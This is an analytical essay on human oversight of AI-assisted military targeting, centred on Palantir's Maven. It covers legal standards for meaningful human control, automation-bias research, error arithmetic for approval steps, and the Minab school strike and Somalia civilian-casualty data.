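Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose there is an even chance that a family of four is in the farmhouse. The expected number of deaths is two if the large bomb would certainly kill everyone inside, and 0.1 if the small missile would have a 5 per cent chance of killing each person inside. Software can calculate these numbers, but whether either is excessive depends partly on whether the launcher is about to fire on a town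 or has broken down. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If the launcher is not about to fire, the commander should probably wait the extra seven minutes for the drone with the small missile. She should also check whether the family is at home.

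Better software can make this duty more demanding. Checking the farmhouse might once have meant phoning another unit and waiting an hour, which may not have been feasible during a battle. If Maven can show recent drone video in two clicks, she has much less excuse for not looking.

These rules require someone to make certain judgments, but they don't expressly require a person to approve each target separately. A person who has neither the facts nor the time can't make those judgments properly. This is why many lawyers and campaigners want the rules to require human control more explicitly.

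### Turning meaningful human control into checks

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase is a demand that people have enough information, time and authority for a use of force to be truly their decision. According to Just Security, it is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase, but several organisations and scholars have tried to make it more precise.

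In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, called on governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. It also wanted a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. People would exercise much of this control before the weapon finds a target.

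Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who study military technology, suggested in 2015 that operators must make informed and conscious decisions. Under their proposal, operators need enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested and the operators trained.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader definition of meaningful human control. They argued that a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Someone must also be able to trace the outcome to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does. By this definition, a person who set strict limits on the system the day before may have meaningful control even if the person who presses the button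 does not.

These accounts suggest five conditions that an inspector could check in a targeting cell.

| Condition | What to check | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the commander can see the evidence for and against the target | The screen shows a label, but she can't open the records behind it |
| Time | How long she has for each decision and how much of it goes on the evidence | She approves difficult cases as quickly as easy ones |
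| Competence | Whether she knows how the models perform in this terrain and weather | She knows only an overall accuracy rate |
| Authority to refuse | Whether she can reject or delay a strike without being punished | Her superiors judge her by the number of targets approved |
| Accountability | Whether an investigator can establish who decided and what they knew | The log records the click but not what was on the screen |

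If one condition fails, the others can become useless. A commander who had to decide on 80 targets an hour would have 45 seconds for each. Reading three records for 20 seconds each would take a minute, so she couldn't read all the evidence even if the software gave her complete access. She would still have the authority to refuse strikes, but no good way to decide which ones to refuse.

There is some evidence of weaknesses in the Pentagon's own preparation. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI,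 and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. If nobody monitors a model in use, a commander has little chance of learning that it has become less accurate in a new region. The sample was small compared with the more than 300 AI projects under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

The directive can require good training, but the Pentagon is also short of staff to provide it. Its responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members must be able to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate.

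### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed binding rules for over a decade, mainly through the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons and set up a formal group in 2016. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security judged in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about which weapons to include.

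A 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for flexibility with the campaigners' demand for control. The group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Even a text agreed at that conference would bind only the states that later accepted it, so the talks don't help a commander using Maven in 2026. The negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a treaty might not cover decision support software, which the directive doesn't cover either.

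### The case against a fixed rule

Requiring a person to approve every target can lead to deaths when there is very little time. Suppose 20 missiles are flying towards a ship at one kilometre a second, and the crew detects them 60 kilometres away. An officer who needs 30 seconds to approve each interception can approve only two before the missiles arrive. For such cases, the directive exempts from senior review certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. These systems may target only equipment, such as missiles, not people.

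Jamming is another difficulty because, as CSIS points out, most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can cut. A weapon that needs permission in its last seconds would then fail, possibly while troops were relying on it. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could continue if they lost the signal. An arrangement like this can keep a person in charge of selecting targets without requiring a link until impact.

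Human approval may also reduce accuracy. A person who overrules a better system makes the results worse, as in the experiment with hotel reviews, and in war those mistakes could harm civilians. If realistic tests showed that software alone would hit fewer civilians, a rule requiring approval would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. The available figures do not show this for Maven. In the 2024 reports, analysts classified more targets correctly than the software did, although those figures are old.

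Supporters of more autonomy also point to competition with other armed forces. The revised US doctrine warns that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. In autumn 2026, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). CSIS argues that the United States must start experimenting because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, yet the same paper states that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The threat may be growing, but this is weak evidence that human approval is already causing the United States to lose a war. CSIS also recommends experimenting in training, which would not require a looser rule in combat.

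These objections are convincing against a rule that somebody must approve every target at the last moment. They are much weaker against limits like those the ICRC proposed, which a commander can set in advance. They are also weak in the case of the truck, where waiting seven minutes could protect a family and might have no downside. A flexible standard can handle both cases, but it lets the military, which gains from speed, decide how much judgment is enough.

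### Whether the vendor or the military sets the limits

Palantir leaves that choice to its customers. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, has said that responsibility stays with the military, which is consistent with the company's letter to EFF about ICE and Karp's 2020 letter to investors.

Mosley's position is mostly right as a description of the law, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on those who plan and decide attacks. There is also a democratic case for it, since voters can remove a government but not the management of a software company. However, his statement does not establish that the people who must answer for a bad strike had a fair chance of preventing it. A commander can be fully responsible in law for a strike they approved based on misleading information on a screen.

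Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly over whether a supplier may forbid uses that the government considers lawful. Keeping Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would probably not have affected Maven, because officials say a person still approves each strike. Such a restriction also doesn't prevent a commander from approving strikes too quickly.

The government has so far been winning the dispute. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to an autumn headline on C4ISRNET. The June memorandum ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up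 to a year.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct. A supplier that can switch off a system during a battle is a danger to soldiers, whereas a restriction agreed before the purchase gives the military time to find another supplier. But after what happened to Anthropic, other companies are likely to take the firm's interpretation seriously.

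A vendor that objects can still decline the work, but this has limited effect if its competitors accept, as three of Anthropic's did for classified networks. In practice, the limits now come mainly from the customer, the Pentagon, which is bound by the law of armed conflict and its own policies. It can rewrite the policies, but it can't change the law by itself.

### What software can secure and what it can't

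Palantir has the most influence over information. Its designers can show the evidence for and against a target side by side, give the age and source of each record, and warn the analyst if two reports rely on the same intercept. They can also display a model's error rate for the local terrain, if someone has measured it. The customer supplies the data and may change the display, but an officer in the middle of an operation mostly has to work with the screen she is given.

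Software can also preserve much of the evidence needed for accountability. A log could record what the commander saw, which records she opened, how long she spent on them, and her final decision. An investigator could then distinguish a careful decision based on bad intelligence from an approval given without looking. But the log only helps if the military keeps it, lets someone independent read it, and acts on what they find.

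The customer mostly controls how much time people have to review each decision. Palantir could build in a minimum review period for targets near homes, with an exception for incoming missiles, but a headquarters that wanted 1,000 decisions an hour would probably ask Palantir to remove it. The headquarters could itself protect review time by adding staff or accepting fewer strikes.

Competence and the authority to refuse depend even more on the military. A program can include a lesson on its weaknesses and make the "reject" button as large as the "approve" button, but it can't give an officer experience of the region or protect her career if she keeps rejecting targets her superiors want to hit. Mosley is right to assign these conditions to the military, though Palantir shares responsibility for what its software shows and hides.

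## How well people check machine recommendations under pressure

The approval step in Maven protects civilians only if the people who approve targets notice the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to do so. A reviewer shows this bias when she skips a check that she could have made and that would have revealed a mistake. Agreeing with the machine isn't a bias in itself, since a reviewer who agrees with a reliable model will usually be right.

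### Why people stop checking

Reviewers learn to trust a machine partly from experience. If a model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer who carefully checks 100 of them has a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors. After a few batches like that, she may reasonably feel that checking is a waste of time. A model that was wrong in 10 per cent of cases would have kept her alert. Improving a model can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors, even if they aren't lazy.

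An analyst who gets used to accurate yellow boxes from Maven in clear weather may also not adjust quickly enough when it snows. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, about half its overall rate.

A reviewer who is short of time has to skip some checks. She can usually approve a target with a click, but to reject one she needs a reason, and she has to open records to find it. The check that could change her mind is often the slowest, so she may be tempted to skip it. More time won't help, though, if she has no independent information. If the label on the screen and the file behind it both come from the same old report, they will agree even if the report is wrong, however long she spends reading the file.

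She can also be blamed more for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing with it. If she rejects a target that turns out to be a rocket launcher, and it fires on troops that evening, her colleagues will know who rejected it. If she approves a strike on what is really a farm lorry, the mistake may never come to light, and she can say she followed the system.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow the AI's advice. People who knew a little followed it too readily,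 and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on Maven could make an officer more likely to accept a bad recommendation than no course would. However, the experiment did not test the effect of training. It compared members of the public with different backgrounds, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

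Colin Holbrook and colleagues came closer to a real targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave them opinions that the researchers had randomized. Participants changed their minds in most of the cases where the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They had some reason to want help, since they had seen each picture only for a moment. Reviewers in a targeting cell that works quickly are also left unsure of their own judgment.

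Trained crews have deferred to machines in combat too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that their system had classified as incoming missiles, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Such training makes sense for a real missile attack, when hesitation can be fatal, but the habit of trust was disastrous when the system mistook aircraft for missiles.

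### Why an approval step does not limit total error

The number of wrong targets that pass review depends on how many targets the system nominates, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers miss. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors. Then 30 of the 100 wrong targets pass. If faster software nominates 10,000 targets with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the errors, 600 of the 1,000 wrong targets pass.

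The table adds two variations. It assumes that reviewers approve every correct target, which is generous to them.

| Nominations | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 70% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 70% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 600 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 120 | 1.2% |

A person approves every target in all four rows. The second row shows that ten times as many errors would get through even if the reviewers stayed just as careful, because there are more nominations. Haste then doubles that number. To keep it at 30, the reviewers would have to catch 97 per cent of the errors while handling ten times as many cases.

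Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If she independently catches 40 per cent of the remaining mistakes, the 600 wrong targets fall to 360. But if both reviewers rely on the same faulty record, all 600 could remain, and the log would show two approvals for each.

A shortage of aircraft or missiles can limit the number of wrong targets struck. If the force can attack only 930 targets, and picks them at random from the approved list in the third row, it will strike about 58 wrong ones. That is far fewer than 600, but nearly twice as many as in the first row for the same number of strikes.

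The last row is the most favourable to the software. If better data and models cut the share of wrong nominations to 2 per cent, each strike is less likely to hit a wrong target than in the first row, even with hurried reviewers. But the total number of wrong targets is four times as high as in the first row. Whether this counts as an improvement depends partly on whether the military would otherwise have carried out the extra strikes less accurately or not at all.

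Human review of targets marked by Lavender, an Israeli system, could reportedly catch very few errors. Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence, not Palantir, developed Lavender. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The officers understood that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

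On those figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been misidentified. Checking that a target is male removes the women among them, but it can't distinguish a militant from a man who has a similar name or now uses a militant's old phone. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists, and said such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't verify the officers' accounts, but if they are roughly right, human approval of each target hardly affected the error rate.

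### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its report. Outsiders know of the findings only from officials who described them anonymously.

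The mistake began long before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the American targeting database still classified it as a military site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but none updated the entry. Satellite pictures had long shown new walls and separate entrances, and eventually a playground.

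The officials said that the order for an overwhelming attack then shortened the time for finalising targets. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, praised the software for the pace it allowed. He said 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning for about a thousand targets before the 2003 Iraq war, and one person had since done the planning for twice as many in two weeks. Even working twelve hours a day without a day off, that person would have had about five minutes for each target.

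The Pentagon had also cut specialists whose job was to look for civilians. Focus.ua's *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school before the attack.

Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg. This is the clearest sign of automation bias. If the officials are right, staff relied on Maven to catch problems in the intelligence, but Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according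 to Paro and Yirak's *Palantalk*.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

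These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the original mistake, and others repeatedly missed it without the pressure of war. Maven cannot have caused those errors, but haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust in the software may well have removed the last chances to catch the mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the evidence for the software's part in the strike is a few anonymous descriptions of what the staff believed. The evidence for the faulty database entry is stronger, because even the sources who disagree about AI's role accept it.

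Another approver would probably not have saved the school if that person had read the same entry. A search for recent changes might have saved it, and software could run that search for thousands of sites. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

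### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. The Intercept published it with Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes. Maven's computer-vision models arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson. The investigation compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row below gives deaths per strike.

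| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

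The change in the last row could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur roughly a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required American forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate study of 884 air operations in four countries, which linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher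 toll per strike, even if the software had no effect.

The figures are also a poor basis for judging Palantir, because Google was still working on Maven when the models reached Somalia, and Palantir's map came later. The models performed so badly there at first that analysts stopped using them, so some of the strikes in the "after" column may have had nothing to do with Maven. The rest are better evidence about early computer vision than about the Maven Smart System of 2026.

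The Intercept acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote that it was "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Its main conclusion, more modest than its headline, was that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but such a small and confounded comparison would probably have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

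Maven could also have contributed to the deaths by increasing the number of strikes, even if it made no single strike more dangerous. One of its aims was to find more targets faster, and the military did carry out more strikes. At a constant error rate, more strikes cause more deaths, as in the second row of the error table. Determining whether this happened in Somalia would require knowing how many of the additional targets came from the models.

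The link between detection and attack is clearer in the 2019 strike during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Syria, because the ground commander attacked a vehicle that only Maven's algorithm had detected. Shabibi adds that most American surveillance was directed at al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five who was heading home with them from work at an olive press, lost his right arm.

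The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR, the American public radio network, investigated the strike, but has never released the results. So it is still unclear what the commander knew about the vehicle, how long he had to decide, and whether anyone considered that it might just be passing. The algorithm had no part in the commander's judgment, but he might never have had to make it without the detection.

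### The case that the software protects civilians

A commander who knows more about a target should make fewer mistakes. Software can show her where the schools are, compare last week's satellite picture with one from ten years ago, and suggest a smaller weapon. If it also saves an analyst an hour of searching, the analyst can use that hour to examine the evidence. People also make terrible mistakes without AI, as the repeated human reviews of the site in Minab show.

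The Pentagon once planned to use AI this way. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to minimise the risk, and the department hired about 166 people to carry out the wider effort, according to Lawfare. By 2026 it had cut the teams that did this work by about 90 per cent, according to Focus.ua. The software was originally meant to support these specialists, so its results without them are not a fair test of the original idea, though they may be a fair test of what the military has now.

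Palantir emphasized civilian protection more in its public case in November 2026. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that superior technology was critical to deterring war and to protecting civilians if war came. According to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*, Karp told investors the same month, "Our products are built to avoid war." He meant that an enemy who expects to suffer enough will decide not to fight.

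The claim that Palantir's software deters war is separate from the claim that it makes targeting accurate. Software could deter one war and still contribute to careless targeting that harms civilians in another. The deterrence claim is also much harder to test, because nobody can count the wars that did not happen. The claim about civilians can be tested, but Palantir has published no figures for it.

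One test would compare strikes in which people used the software with similar strikes in which they did not. The military would have to record whether Maven detected the target, organised the evidence or only recommended the weapon. It would also have to record the rules in force, the terrain, the number of civilians nearby and what an independent investigator found afterwards. A researcher would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, and the Somalia investigation had 217 strikes altogether.

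The war with Iran provided enough strikes to study but perhaps no comparison group, because Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes there, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. The records may also be incomplete. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication" that AI had played a part, which is weaker evidence than a log showing which tools the staff had used.

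The Army could measure how well people catch the machine's mistakes more quickly with an exercise. It could mix 50 false targets into a list of 500, vary the time reviewers have for each, and count how many false ones they reject. Some reviewers could see the machine's label at once, and others only after giving their own opinion. Airports test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Nobody would get hurt, and the Army would learn whether reviewers catch closer to 70 per cent of false targets or 40. It would still have to check that people behave the same way when the targets are real.

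### Feedback in fraud and in targeting

PayPal's investigators learned about many of their mistakes without running an exercise. Charge-backs revealed stolen cards they had let through, and honest customers complained when their money was frozen. These signals were imperfect because some customers lied and others gave up, but both came from people outside the company who had a strong reason to report mistakes. In a charge-back, the card network also took the money back whether or not PayPal agreed.

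A target reviewer gets much less feedback. The people who know that a strike was a mistake may be dead, or living where no American official can safely visit them. If they make a claim, the military that carried out the strike decides whether to believe it. Barakat survived and could say where he had been working, and a national broadcaster was investigating his case. The military still recorded no civilian harm, so the people who approved the strike may have concluded that they were right.

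The US military can be slow to correct such a record, as it was after a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018. It first denied killing any civilians. According to Mail & Guardian, a military investigator soon concluded that the strike had killed a woman, a child and four men. He blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced, but found that the strike had complied with the rules. US Africa Command did not admit the killings until 2019.

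Reviewers may also err because of how the military counts casualties. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting every man of military age it killed as a combatant. If so, it would record a strike that mistakenly killed four farmers as a success, and any model or reviewer that learned from the record would become more confident about similar targets.

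Public feedback has since become scarcer in Somalia. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, saying this was temporary while the new administration settled its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the command had not resumed publishing them as of December 2026, although it had announced at least 104 strikes that year. Repeating the Airwars comparison for these years would mean relying almost entirely on local reports.

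Elsewhere, official confirmation of civilian deaths has taken more than a year. In a report that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two 2025 strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). PayPal's charge-backs also came late, but soon enough to help against thieves who were still using the same method. After a year or more, the analyst who approved a target may have moved to another post, and the software may have changed several times.

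Military reviewers may see classified assessments, so they could be learning more than these cases suggest, but only if the assessments are right. Reviewers are also unlikely to find out whether many of the targets they rejected were real. If nobody strikes a truck, the reviewer may never learn whether it carried a rocket launcher, unless the launcher is later fired.

PayPal also had to respond to its feedback, because it could have lost the right to accept cards if it had too many charge-backs. Hudson points out that the US military has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A targeting cell could therefore keep working at the same pace even after somebody noticed that its errors were increasing.
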